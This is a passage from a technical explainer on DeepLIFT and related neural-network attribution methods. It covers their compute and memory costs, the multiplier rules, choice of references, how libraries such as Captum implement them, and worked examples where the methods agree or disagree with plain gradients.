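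Baur and Strassen's theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) proves a weaker form of the result, in which the relative cost is still independent of the number of inputs, but for a generalised kind of gradient that allows for such kinks. The gradient has to be generalised because its value at a kink depends on a convention. In the running example, the input (0, 1) puts $z_1$ at exactly zero. The gradients are then −1 and 1 if the software treats the ReLU's slope at zero as 0, as most does, but they would be 2 and 4 if it used 1.

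### Storing the activations

The bounds above count arithmetic, not memory. A forward pass on its own can discard a layer's activations after using them, but a backward pass needs many of them again, in reverse order. A ReLU requires only one bit, to record whether its input was positive. A multiplication of two activations requires both, since each is the derivative of the product with respect to the other.

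The storage a backward pass needs can grow, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*. Kakati and Puhan measured 0.02 gigabytes of graphics memory for a forward pass of VMamba-T and 0.15 for gradient times input, about seven times as much. A graphics card that barely fits a model may therefore have enough memory for occlusion but not for a backward pass.

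*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes that activations can be recomputed instead of stored. Software can also store some and recompute the rest, which is called checkpointing. In a network of 100 layers, it might store the activations of every tenth layer during the forward pass. During the backward pass, it reruns ten layers at a time, starting from the nearest stored layer before them. It then holds about 20 layers' activations at once instead of 100, and the recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass. Griewank writes that a better schedule can limit the growth in both memory and time to the logarithm of the number of operations.

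### One backward pass per output

Explaining a thousand outputs separately takes a thousand backward passes, although they can share a single forward pass and its stored activations.

No algorithm can avoid this computation in general. Griewank shows this with the function $F(x) = b \sin(a^\top x)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constant vectors with $n$ and $m$ entries. Evaluating it takes about $n + m$ multiplications: $n$ to combine the inputs into one number, and $m$ to scale the sine of that number for each output. But it has $nm$ derivatives, one for each pair of input and output, and they are usually all different. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, evaluating the function takes about 2,000 multiplications, and listing its derivatives means writing down a million numbers.

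Perturbation doesn't need a separate pass for each output. For a photo classifier with 1,000 classes, scoring the input for every class takes 196 runs on altered images with 196-patch occlusion, but 1,000 backward passes with gradient times input. Perturbation is therefore attractive when there are many outputs and few features. When there are few features, such as 12 columns in a table or a dozen regions in a photograph, backpropagation saves little computation even for a single output.

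In the BPNet timings by Nair and colleagues, the method related to DeepLIFT took about 1.7 seconds per output, assuming its total time divides evenly among the 1,001 outputs. By this rough estimate, it would have been faster than mutagenesis for up to about 26 outputs.

Often the user doesn't need separate scores for each output. The backward pass can explain any weighted sum of the outputs by starting with the weights instead of a single 1. For example, to explain in one pass why a classifier scores "dog" above "wolf", the user starts with 1 at the dog logit, −1 at the wolf logit and 0 everywhere else. A biologist interested in a protein's total binding along a stretch of DNA could start with 1 at every position. The user has to choose the weights before the pass, but can reuse stored perturbation results to answer new questions about the outputs later.

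### Methods that need several passes

Some backpropagation methods repeat the forward and backward passes. Ancona and colleagues note that the number of repetitions doesn't depend on the number of input features and is generally much smaller than the number of runs perturbation methods need. Integrated Gradients, for example, takes one forward and one backward pass per step, so 30 steps take 30 of each.

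DeepLIFT needs an extra forward pass for the reference, plus a couple of subtractions and a division at each nonlinearity for its ratios of differences. In theory, then, it should take little more than one forward pass longer than gradient times input. If every input shares the same reference, such as an all-black image, the software can run that pass once and keep the activations. With DNA, each sequence usually gets its own shuffled references, so ten shuffles add ten forward passes. They also require ten backward passes, because the ratios differ for each reference.

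### Measured times on one network

Kakati and Puhan's preprint, not yet peer reviewed, shows how far an implementation's running time can be from the count on paper. Their method, MambaLIFT, adapts DeepLIFT to the operations in VMamba. They timed it on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory against other backpropagation methods, including MambaLRP, which also sends a modified signal backwards but uses no reference. The table gives their median times for one image on VMamba-T, the smaller of two versions. The third column divides each time by that of a forward pass.

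| Method | Seconds per image | Forward passes in the same time | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 0.012 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.027 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 0.191 | 16 | 1.18 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 181 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in one batch | 3.17 | 264 | 2.26 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | 8.66 | 722 | 0.54 |

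Gradient times input takes a little over twice as long as a forward pass, consistent with the cheap gradient principle. Integrated Gradients takes less than the 0.81 seconds that 30 separate steps would need at 0.027 seconds each. It uses almost eight times as much memory as gradient times input, which suggests that the software processed several steps at once.

MambaLIFT with one reference took as long as about 180 forward passes. Kakati and Puhan did not time occlusion, but with 196 patches at 0.012 seconds per forward pass, it would take about 2.4 seconds, nearly the same as MambaLIFT. Occlusion might well be faster if it processed the patches in batches. Integrated Gradients needed only 0.0064 seconds per step for a forward and a backward pass together, and at that rate 196 forward passes would take at most 1.3 seconds.

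Kakati and Puhan attribute the long times mainly to double-precision arithmetic, which is far slower than single precision on consumer graphics cards, and to running a separate backward pass for each reference, so these times don't show that DeepLIFT is inherently slow. They caution that the table compares existing implementations, which use different numerical precisions. MambaLRP also had to handle VMamba's unusual operations, yet it took less than five times as long as a forward pass, which suggests that specialised backward rules needn't be slow. Results were similar for the larger version of the network, where a forward pass took 0.018 seconds, gradient times input took 0.040 and MambaLIFT with one reference took 3.23.

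The comparison with occlusion also depends on how finely one divides the image. MambaLIFT takes 2.17 seconds to score all 50,176 pixels, whereas occlusion by patch gives 196 scores. Occluding the pixels one at a time would take about ten minutes, with one forward pass per pixel. Gradient times input scores all of them in 0.027 seconds.

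## DeepLIFT step by step

DeepLIFT keeps the structure of ordinary backpropagation and changes only the number by which the backward pass multiplies at each nonlinearity. An ordinary gradient uses the slope of the nonlinearity's curve at the actual input. DeepLIFT draws a straight line between two points on the curve, one for the reference and one for the actual input, and uses the slope of that line. The algorithm has six steps:

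1. Choose a reference input and an output to explain, normally a logit.
2. Run the network forward on the actual input and on the reference, and store the activations from both runs.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get every unit's difference-from-reference.
4. Assign a local multiplier to every weighted connection and every nonlinearity.
5. Start at the chosen output with the number 1 and go backwards through the network, multiplying by the local multipliers and adding the results wherever one unit feeds several others.
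6. Multiply the number that arrives at each input by that input's difference-from-reference. The products are the attributions.

### Contributions and multipliers

Let $t$ be the output to explain, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be units that together determine it. Shrikumar and colleagues write $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ for the contribution of the change in $x_i$ to the change in $t$. They require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t,$$

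which is the summation-to-delta property. The units $x_i$ can be the network's inputs or the units of a hidden layer, as long as they are all needed to compute $t$ and nothing else is. DeepLIFT can therefore score a hidden layer in the same backward pass. For some image tasks, the Kundaje Lab notes recommend scoring a higher convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

The multiplier is the contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

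$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

If a unit changed by 2 and contributed 6 to the output, its multiplier is 3. A partial derivative is also a change in output divided by a change in input, but it is defined for infinitely small changes, while the multiplier uses the full difference between the reference and the actual input.

### The chain rule for multipliers

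Suppose the inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $h_j$, which in turn feed the output $t$. If we know the multipliers for each of the two steps, DeepLIFT defines the multiplier for both steps together as

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}.$$

For derivatives, the corresponding formula is a theorem. For multipliers it is a definition, and its justification is that it preserves the sum. To prove this, multiply each input's multiplier by its difference, add up the products, and change the order of the two sums:

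$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t} \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}\, \Delta h_j = \Delta t.$$

The second equality applies summation-to-delta from the inputs to each hidden unit, and the third applies it from the hidden units to the output. For a deeper network, we repeat the argument one layer at a time.

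The proof assumes only that the contributions at each step add up, so the total is correct for any number of layers. A single operation that breaks this assumption can make the final total wrong. The proof also doesn't show that the total is divided sensibly among the inputs, because many other divisions would have the same total.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same in both runs, so it cancels and leaves $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is its weight $w_i$, just as in an ordinary backward pass. Biases never receive a score, but they affect the result because they help determine where the two runs fall on the curve of the next nonlinearity.

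The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. If $h = f(z)$, the whole change in $h$ must come from $z$, so summation-to-delta leaves only one possible multiplier:

$$m_{\Delta z \Delta h} = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'},$$

where $z'$ is the value of $z$ on the reference. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 if $z$ is positive in both runs and 0 if it is negative in both. If $z$ crosses zero between the runs, the ratio is the fraction of the distance between $z'$ and $z$ that lies above zero.

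When several inputs feed the same $z$, the Rescale rule applies the same ratio to all of them. If the ReLU cuts off a third of the change in $z$, every input loses a third of its contribution through that unit. This proportional split is debatable because nothing in the network requires it. The RevealCancel rule, explained in a later section, divides the loss differently.

### The running example

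In the small network, $z_1$ rose from −1 on the reference to 2 on the actual input, and $h_1$ rose from 0 to 2. Its ReLU therefore has the multiplier 2/3. The other hidden unit fell from 2 to 1 both before and after its ReLU, so its multiplier is $(-1)/(-1) = 1$. The remaining local multipliers are the weights. Going backwards from $y$ gives:

| Quantity | Calculation of the multiplier | Multiplier | Difference-from-reference | Contribution |
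|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | weight 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $h_2$ | weight 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $z_1$ | 2/3 × 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $z_2$ | 1 × 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_1$ | 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The contributions add up to 5 in each layer: 6 − 1 for the activations, 6 − 1 for the weighted sums and 2 + 3 for the inputs. The output rose from 2 to 7, so 5 is the correct total.

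We can also follow each input's share along the two paths. The change in $x_1$ raised $z_1$ by 2 and the change in $x_2$ raised it by 1, but one of those three units only brought $z_1$ up to zero. The Rescale rule therefore cuts both shares by a third, to 4/3 and 2/3, and multiplying by the weight of 3 gives 4 and 2. Through $h_2$, $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 and $x_2$ raises it by 1. The totals are $4 - 2 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $2 + 1 = 3$ for $x_2$.

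DeepLIFT calculates both scores only from the network's runs at the two endpoints and the rules for dividing the difference between their outputs. It doesn't measure the effect of changing one input. Switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 1 or 4, depending on $x_2$, but DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of 2. Measuring those two effects would require running the network on the mixed inputs, which DeepLIFT never does.

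### When the denominator is near zero

The ratio $\Delta h / \Delta z$ is undefined when $z$ is the same in both runs, and rounding errors can distort it when the two values are very close. Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative of $f$ at $z'$ in these cases, because the ratio approaches that derivative as $z$ approaches $z'$.

This happens in the running example if we move the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The reference output is then 1, with $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$. The actual input still gives $z_2 = 1$ because the changes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel. If we replace the missing ratio with the ReLU's derivative, 1, the input multipliers are 2 and 4. Both inputs differ from the reference by 1, so the contributions are 2 and 4, which add up to the required 6. If we used 0 for the missing ratio, the contributions would be 3 and 3, which also add up to 6. The substitute affects only how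 DeepLIFT divides the total between the inputs, so checking the total would not reveal a bad choice.

Captum switches to the derivative when the difference is smaller than $10^{-10}$. That threshold is low for single-precision arithmetic, where numbers near 1 can be distinguished only to about $10^{-7}$. A difference of about $10^{-7}$ may be only rounding error, yet it is far above the threshold. Captum's documentation recommends adjusting the threshold to the model's precision.

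### A replacement for the gradient function

A programmer doesn't have to write a separate backward pass for DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues proved that the Rescale version gives the same result as ordinary backpropagation with one function replaced. They write the derivative of an output with respect to an input as a sum over all paths between the two:

$$\frac{\partial^{g} y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \Bigl(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Bigr).$$

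Along each path, we multiply the weights and one factor $g$ for each nonlinearity, then add up the products from all the paths. Setting $g$ to the derivative $f'(z)$ gives the ordinary gradient, and setting it to the ratio $(f(z) - f(z'))/(z - z')$ gives DeepLIFT's multiplier. In the running example, the path from $x_1$ through $h_1$ gives $1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 3 = 2$ and the path through $h_2$ gives $(-1) \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = -1$, so the multiplier of $x_1$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, as before.

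The proof is short because the two chain rules have the same form and the multiplier of a weighted sum is its weight, so the two calculations can differ only at the nonlinearities. Deep-learning libraries already apply the chain rule and let programmers override the derivative of an operation. Ancona and colleagues show such an override in five lines of TensorFlow for layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ and no reference. An override for DeepLIFT also needs the activations from the reference run.

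Captum gets these activations by running the network in a single call on a batch that contains both the actual input and the reference. It attaches a small function, called a hook, to each nonlinear layer to store the layer's input and output. During the backward pass, another hook replaces the layer's gradient with the incoming number times $\Delta h / \Delta z$. Captum then multiplies the result at the inputs by the difference between input and reference. The supported layers include the ReLU and several of its variants, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent, the softmax and max pooling.

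PyHealth, a library for health-care models, also uses hooks, but it runs the reference input before the actual input. It applies the Rescale ratio only to nonlinearities that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. This is correct for weighted sums, but for other operations the contributions may not add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs.

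### Reused layers, function calls and max pooling

Hooks can behave differently on two versions of a network's code that compute exactly the same function. A ReLU has no weights, so programmers often create one ReLU layer and call it at several points in the network. In Captum, the second call then overwrites the values stored from the first. The backward pass reaches the later call first, uses the stored values and deletes them. When it reaches the earlier call, the values are missing, and Captum stops with an error message that includes an instruction to use each layer only once. Creating a separate ReLU for each position fixes the problem without changing the model's predictions.

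If the code calls a ReLU directly as a function instead of creating a layer, the problem can be worse because there may be no error message. Hooks on layers don't run for that call, so the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative there. In the running example, the scores would then be 4 and 4, the same as for gradient times input, and would add up to 8 instead of 5. Captum's current source code intercepts many such calls while the network runs, including the common activation functions, exponentials, squares, products of two activations and the softmax. Users of a version that relies on hooks alone have to rewrite the calls as layers.

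On request, Captum also returns the convergence delta, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. In the faulty calculation above, the gap would be 3. The delta is worth requesting because it catches missed nonlinearities, although it cannot catch a correct total that is split wrongly among the inputs.

Max pooling passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. The Rescale rule doesn't cover it because it has more than one input. Shrikumar and colleagues used ordinary gradients for max pooling and listed a better treatment as an open question. Suppose a window contains 5 and 1 on the actual input, and 0 and 3 on the reference. The maximum rises from 3 to 5, a change of 2. The gradient is 1 for the first position and 0 for the second, so the first position would contribute $1 \cdot (5 - 0) = 5$, which is more than the change in the maximum.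 Captum instead assigns a rise in the maximum to the position that is largest on the actual input, and a fall to the position that was largest on the reference. In this window, the first position gets the full change of 2.

The problem arises only if the two maxima are in different positions, and according to the Kundaje Lab notes, it had not mattered much in the lab's own work. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package that offers another solution, treating max pooling as an average during the backward pass.

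### What the libraries support

The original DeepLIFT library supports the Rescale and RevealCancel rules, and its genomics setting uses Rescale for convolutional layers and RevealCancel for fully connected ones. But its developers tested it with TensorFlow 1.14, which dates from 2019, and haven't updated it in about four years. Most newer libraries override gradients, which makes RevealCancel hard to implement, according to the Kundaje Lab notes. Captum's documentation lists RevealCancel as a feature for later releases.

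| Library | Rules | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepLIFT | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture | one or several per input |
| Captum | Rescale | zeros by default; a separate class averages over several |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | Rescale | averages over several |
| DeepExplain | Rescale | one for all inputs |
| innsight | Rescale or RevealCancel | zeros by default; a separate method averages over several |

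DeepExplainer, from the library for Lundberg and Lee's SHAP values, and DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, are separate tools despite their similar names. According to the Kundaje Lab notes, both give the same scores as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule for networks of weighted sums, convolutions and one-input nonlinearities. On the graphics processor, DeepExplainer processes one example at a time against all its references, so it may be slow for many examples with only one reference. DeepExplain processes many examples at once but uses the same reference for all of them, so it can't use references made by shuffling each DNA sequence.

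DeepExplain and DeepExplainer also treat products of activations differently. DeepExplain uses ordinary gradients for them, so its scores probably won't add up to the change in output, whereas DeepExplainer has a rule that preserves the total. Captum's current source code uses the same division as DeepExplainer.

### Choosing the reference

Because a contribution is a multiplier times a difference, an input that equals its reference value always scores zero. With an all-black reference for handwritten digits, DeepLIFT can divide the output only among the pixels of the strokes. The black background scores zero, even where the empty space inside a 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8.

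Zero was the background value in Shrikumar and colleagues' digits, but it may mean something else in other data. Ancona and colleagues also used a zero reference for handwritten digits, but they had scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1. Their reference was therefore a uniform grey, and background pixels could receive scores. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice. If a network has no biases and all its nonlinearities map zero to zero, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero. With biases, the output is often still close to zero in practice. Captum and innsight use zeros by default, so a user who has rescaled the data should check what zero now represents.

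DNA models usually represent each letter by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. In their simulated sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues drew these letters with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and used the same four numbers as the reference at every position. An A then differs from the reference by 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Each of these differences gets a contribution, and the four contributions add up to the position's score. Every letter differs from this reference, so no position automatically scores zero. However, a real sequence has exactly one letter at each position, so the network's output for the reference is its response to an input unlike any it was trained on.

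A shuffled copy of the sequence avoids this problem because it consists of ordinary letters. Geneticists often use a shuffle that also preserves how many times each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, but not the longer patterns. With any single shuffle, some positions keep their original letter and get a score of zero, even if that letter matters. At the frequencies above, a simple shuffle would leave about 26% of the positions unchanged.

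Averaging over several shuffles makes such accidents harmless. The averaged scores add up to the output on the actual input minus the average output on the references:

$$\sum_i \bar{\phi}_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x'_k).$$

In the running example, the reference (0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3, and the reference (1, 0) gives 2 and 4. The average scores are 2 and 3.5. They add up to 5.5, which is the actual output of 7 minus the average reference output of 1.5. Running DeepLIFT once on the averaged reference, (0.5, 0), would save a pass, but it gives different scores, 2.1 and 3.4.

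Captum's *DeepLiftShap* class averages in this way, and so does tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. In the latter, the final step is usually to keep only the scores of the letters present in the sequence. The references can also be real examples. To explain a network that predicts daily bicycle rentals, Koenen and Wright compare a day with a sample of days from the same data, using at most 100 references by default. For one cold day, the network predicted 2,994 rentals, and the contributions of the weather and calendar inputs add up to −1,416, the difference from the average prediction. These contributions explain why the prediction was so low, which somebody might want to know.

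The Kundaje Lab notes also recommend checking the network's output on the reference. If the classifier gives a black reference image a high score for "night sky", even though the image might seem neutral to a person, the attributions for a night-time photograph will account only for the small difference between the two images' scores.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, propose a different kind of reference for classifiers that look for attacks in records of network traffic. An all-zero record is a poor reference here because it may describe traffic that cannot exist, such as a connection that uses no protocol at all. They use a real record from the training data instead, choosing the one whose logit is closest to the decision threshold:

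$$x' = \arg\min_{u} |s_c(u) - \tau_c|,$$

where $s_c(u)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the training record $u$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold for that class. The Rescale rule stays the same. Since the reference output is close to the threshold, the contributions add up to roughly the margin by which the network made its decision. That suits an analyst who wants to know what pushed a record over the line.

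The record closest to the threshold may have little else in common with the one being examined. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave matching the two records' protocols as an optional extension, so a difference in protocol could receive much of the credit just because of which record happened to be closest. On their test of how well the scores track changes in the output, the new reference did about as well as a reference of all zeros, with average correlations of 0.54 and 0.51.

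### Choosing the output

As the first section explained, scores for a probability can shrink when the evidence gets stronger. Under the Rescale rule, explaining the probability instead of the logit adds a step to the backward pass that multiplies every score by the change in probability divided by the change in logit. In that section's example, the probability rose by 0.5 in both cases, so the factor is 0.01 where the logit rose by 50 and 0.0025 where it rose by 200. All inputs within one prediction get the same factor, so their relative scores stay the same, but scores from different predictions are no longer comparable.

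The logits of a softmax raise another difficulty. The probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},$$

where $c_i$ is the logit of that class. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels out. An input that raises all the logits by 3 therefore has no effect on the prediction, yet DeepLIFT gives it a score of 3 for whichever class the user asks about.

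Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the input's average contribution over all $n$ classes. If $a_i$ is the input's contribution to the logit of class $i$, its corrected score for that class is

$$a_i - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}.$$

An input that contributes 3 to every class now scores 0 for all of them. An input that contributes 4, 1 and 1 to three classes scores 2, −1 and −1, so it counts in favour of the first class and against the other two. The corrected scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the average change over all the logits.

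Applying the formula directly would take one backward pass per class, because it requires the contributions to every class. But the backward pass can start from any weighted combination of logits, so one pass is enough if it starts with $1 - 1/n$ at the chosen class and $-1/n$ at each of the others. For ten digits, these are 0.9 and −0.1. The Kundaje Lab's notes suggest getting the same result by subtracting the average over the classes from the weights that lead into the softmax. This shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the predictions.

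The correction makes no difference if the question is why the network preferred one class to another. For example, to find the pixels that made a digit look like an 8 rather than a 3, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8. The correction subtracts the same amount from both scores, so it cancels out.

The original DeepLIFT library explains the logit by default, targeting the layer before a final sigmoid or softmax. innsight also ignores the last activation function by default, but Captum explains whatever the model returns. If the model ends in a softmax layer, Captum's rule divides the change in a class's probability by the change in that class's own logit, so the inputs get credit only through that logit. Suppose the probability of "dog" rises only because the logit for "wolf" fell. The "dog" logit hasn't changed, so the pixels that lowered "wolf"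 get no credit through the ratio, and the scores may not add up to the rise. Removing the softmax and explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

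## Where DeepLIFT and gradients disagree

In the running example, gradient times input gives both inputs a score of 4, while DeepLIFT gives them 2 and 3. On some other networks, the two methods return identical scores. With the same reference, they can differ only if some nonlinearity's slope at the actual input differs from its average slope between the reference and the actual input. The Rescale rule uses this average slope.

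### Where the scores agree

In a linear model, the DeepLIFT multiplier and the gradient for each input both equal the input's weight. Gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero, so it gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with that reference. If the reference isn't zero, the fair comparison is between DeepLIFT and the gradient times each input's difference-from-reference. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and Integrated Gradients also give the same scores for a linear model with a zero reference. They also prove that none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs from a nonlinear model, because one score per input cannot capture how the inputs interact.

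The scores also agree if the actual input is close enough to the reference, since the Rescale ratio then approaches the derivative. In a ReLU network, the match is exact when each ReLU's input has the same sign in both runs. If the reference in the running example is (1, 1), then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 2, both positive, as they are on the actual input. The output rises from 5 to 7, and both methods give 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

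Inputs far from the reference can also get identical scores if the network has only ReLUs, no biases and a reference of zero. This follows from two results that Ancona and colleagues prove about ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output's value, called its relevance. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their weighted activations. The ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

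In the running example, the output's 7 splits into 6 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. The value $z_1 = 2$ consists of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias, so these three get 6, 3 and −3. The value $z_2 = 1$ consists of −2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and 2 from the bias, and they get these same amounts. Each input ends up with 4, the same as for gradient times input, and the biases together get −1. The results match because, for a ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ that LRP uses at each nonlinearity equals the slope.

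The other result concerns DeepLIFT. Without biases, and with nonlinearities that map zero to zero, an input of all zeros gives every unit a reference value of zero. The Rescale ratio then becomes

$$\frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'} = \frac{f(z) - 0}{z - 0} = \frac{f(z)}{z},$$

which is the ratio in ε-LRP. For a ReLU network without biases, the Rescale rule, ε-LRP and gradient times input must therefore all agree. If we remove the biases from the running example, $z_1$ becomes 3, $z_2$ becomes −1 and the output becomes 9, and all three methods give 6 and 3.

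Whether these methods agree depends on the nonlinearity. The hyperbolic tangent maps zero to zero, so without biases DeepLIFT still agrees with ε-LRP, but neither agrees with gradient times input because $\tanh(z)/z$ is not the slope of $\tanh$ at $z$. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so ε-LRP's ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful scores on sigmoid networks. DeepLIFT subtracts the reference output, so with $z' = 0$ its ratio at $z = 0.01$ is about 0.25.

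### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build networks in which gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so the same ReLUs stay on along the whole line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and averaging it, as Integrated Gradients does, changes nothing. One backward pass replaces the 20 to 300 steps that Integrated Gradients usually needs.

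The table covers three image classifiers, each trained with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's top five guesses. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
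|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating Integrated Gradients in steps. Removing the biases also made the AlexNet robust to low contrast, because dimming an image then multiplies all its logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy on low-contrast images.

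Hesse and colleagues wanted scores that were fast enough to use during training, where a penalty on the scores can discourage a network from relying on the wrong inputs. By their estimate, training a ResNet-50 with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over 32 sampled references, would take about 130 times as long as training with their method. However, their method always uses zero as the reference. They recommend first checking whether a given model works well enough without its bias terms.

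### Saturation

A single ReLU is enough to build the sum capped at 1 from the discussion of redundant inputs:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

At the input (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1, where its slope is zero, so both gradients are 0, as are the occlusion scores.

On the reference input (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1. From the reference to the actual input, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1/2. Working backwards from $y$, we multiply −1 by 1/2 and then by the weight of −1, which gives each input a multiplier of 1/2. Both inputs rose by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole output.

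The difference is clearest when both inputs rise together:

| $i_1 = i_2$ | Output | Gradient times input, each | DeepLIFT, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient times input agrees with DeepLIFT until the output reaches its cap, then drops to zero just when the evidence is strongest.

Smooth nonlinearities have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives 0 for the reference input and 10 for the actual input. Its output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, so the Rescale multiplier is about 0.05. The gradient at 10 is about 0.000045, over a thousand times smaller.

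*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines a formal requirement called sensitivity that rules out this failure. If the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. For example, take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with a reference of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. DeepLIFT passes this test because its scores must add up to 1 and only one feature changed. Occlusion also passes, because resetting that feature restores the reference output. The capped sum with two inputs is therefore harder than the case this requirement covers.

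### Thresholds

Gradients can also overstate an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, with a bias of −10 and a reference of 0.

| $x$ | Output | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

As $x$ passes 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10, although the output has barely changed. The bias contributes an offsetting −10, but the scores don't include it. DeepLIFT assigns $x$ the actual change in output, so its score rises smoothly from 0.

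Shrikumar and colleagues also saw the effect in a trained network, using their artificial DNA sequences. They compared the score of each short stretch with how closely it matched the binding pattern of the protein TAL1, measured as log-odds against background sequence. Gradient-based scores rose sharply at a log-odds of around 7 and then differed little between weaker and stronger matches. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scores rose more gradually. Gradient-based scores could therefore overstate the importance of a weak match such as CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from the CAGATG in the real pattern.

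DeepLIFT's scores can also jump. Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0), which puts the ReLU's input at its kink. At (5, 5.01) the output is 0 and both scores are 0. At (5.01, 5) the output is 0.01 and the Rescale ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the scores are 5.01 and −5. The total has changed by only 0.01, but each score has jumped by about 5. Integrated Gradients jumps in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues claim only that DeepLIFT avoids jumps caused by biases, and this network has no biases. The bias-free networks of Hesse and colleagues can have the same problem, since a zero reference puts the input of every ReLU at its kink.

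### A small change or the whole difference

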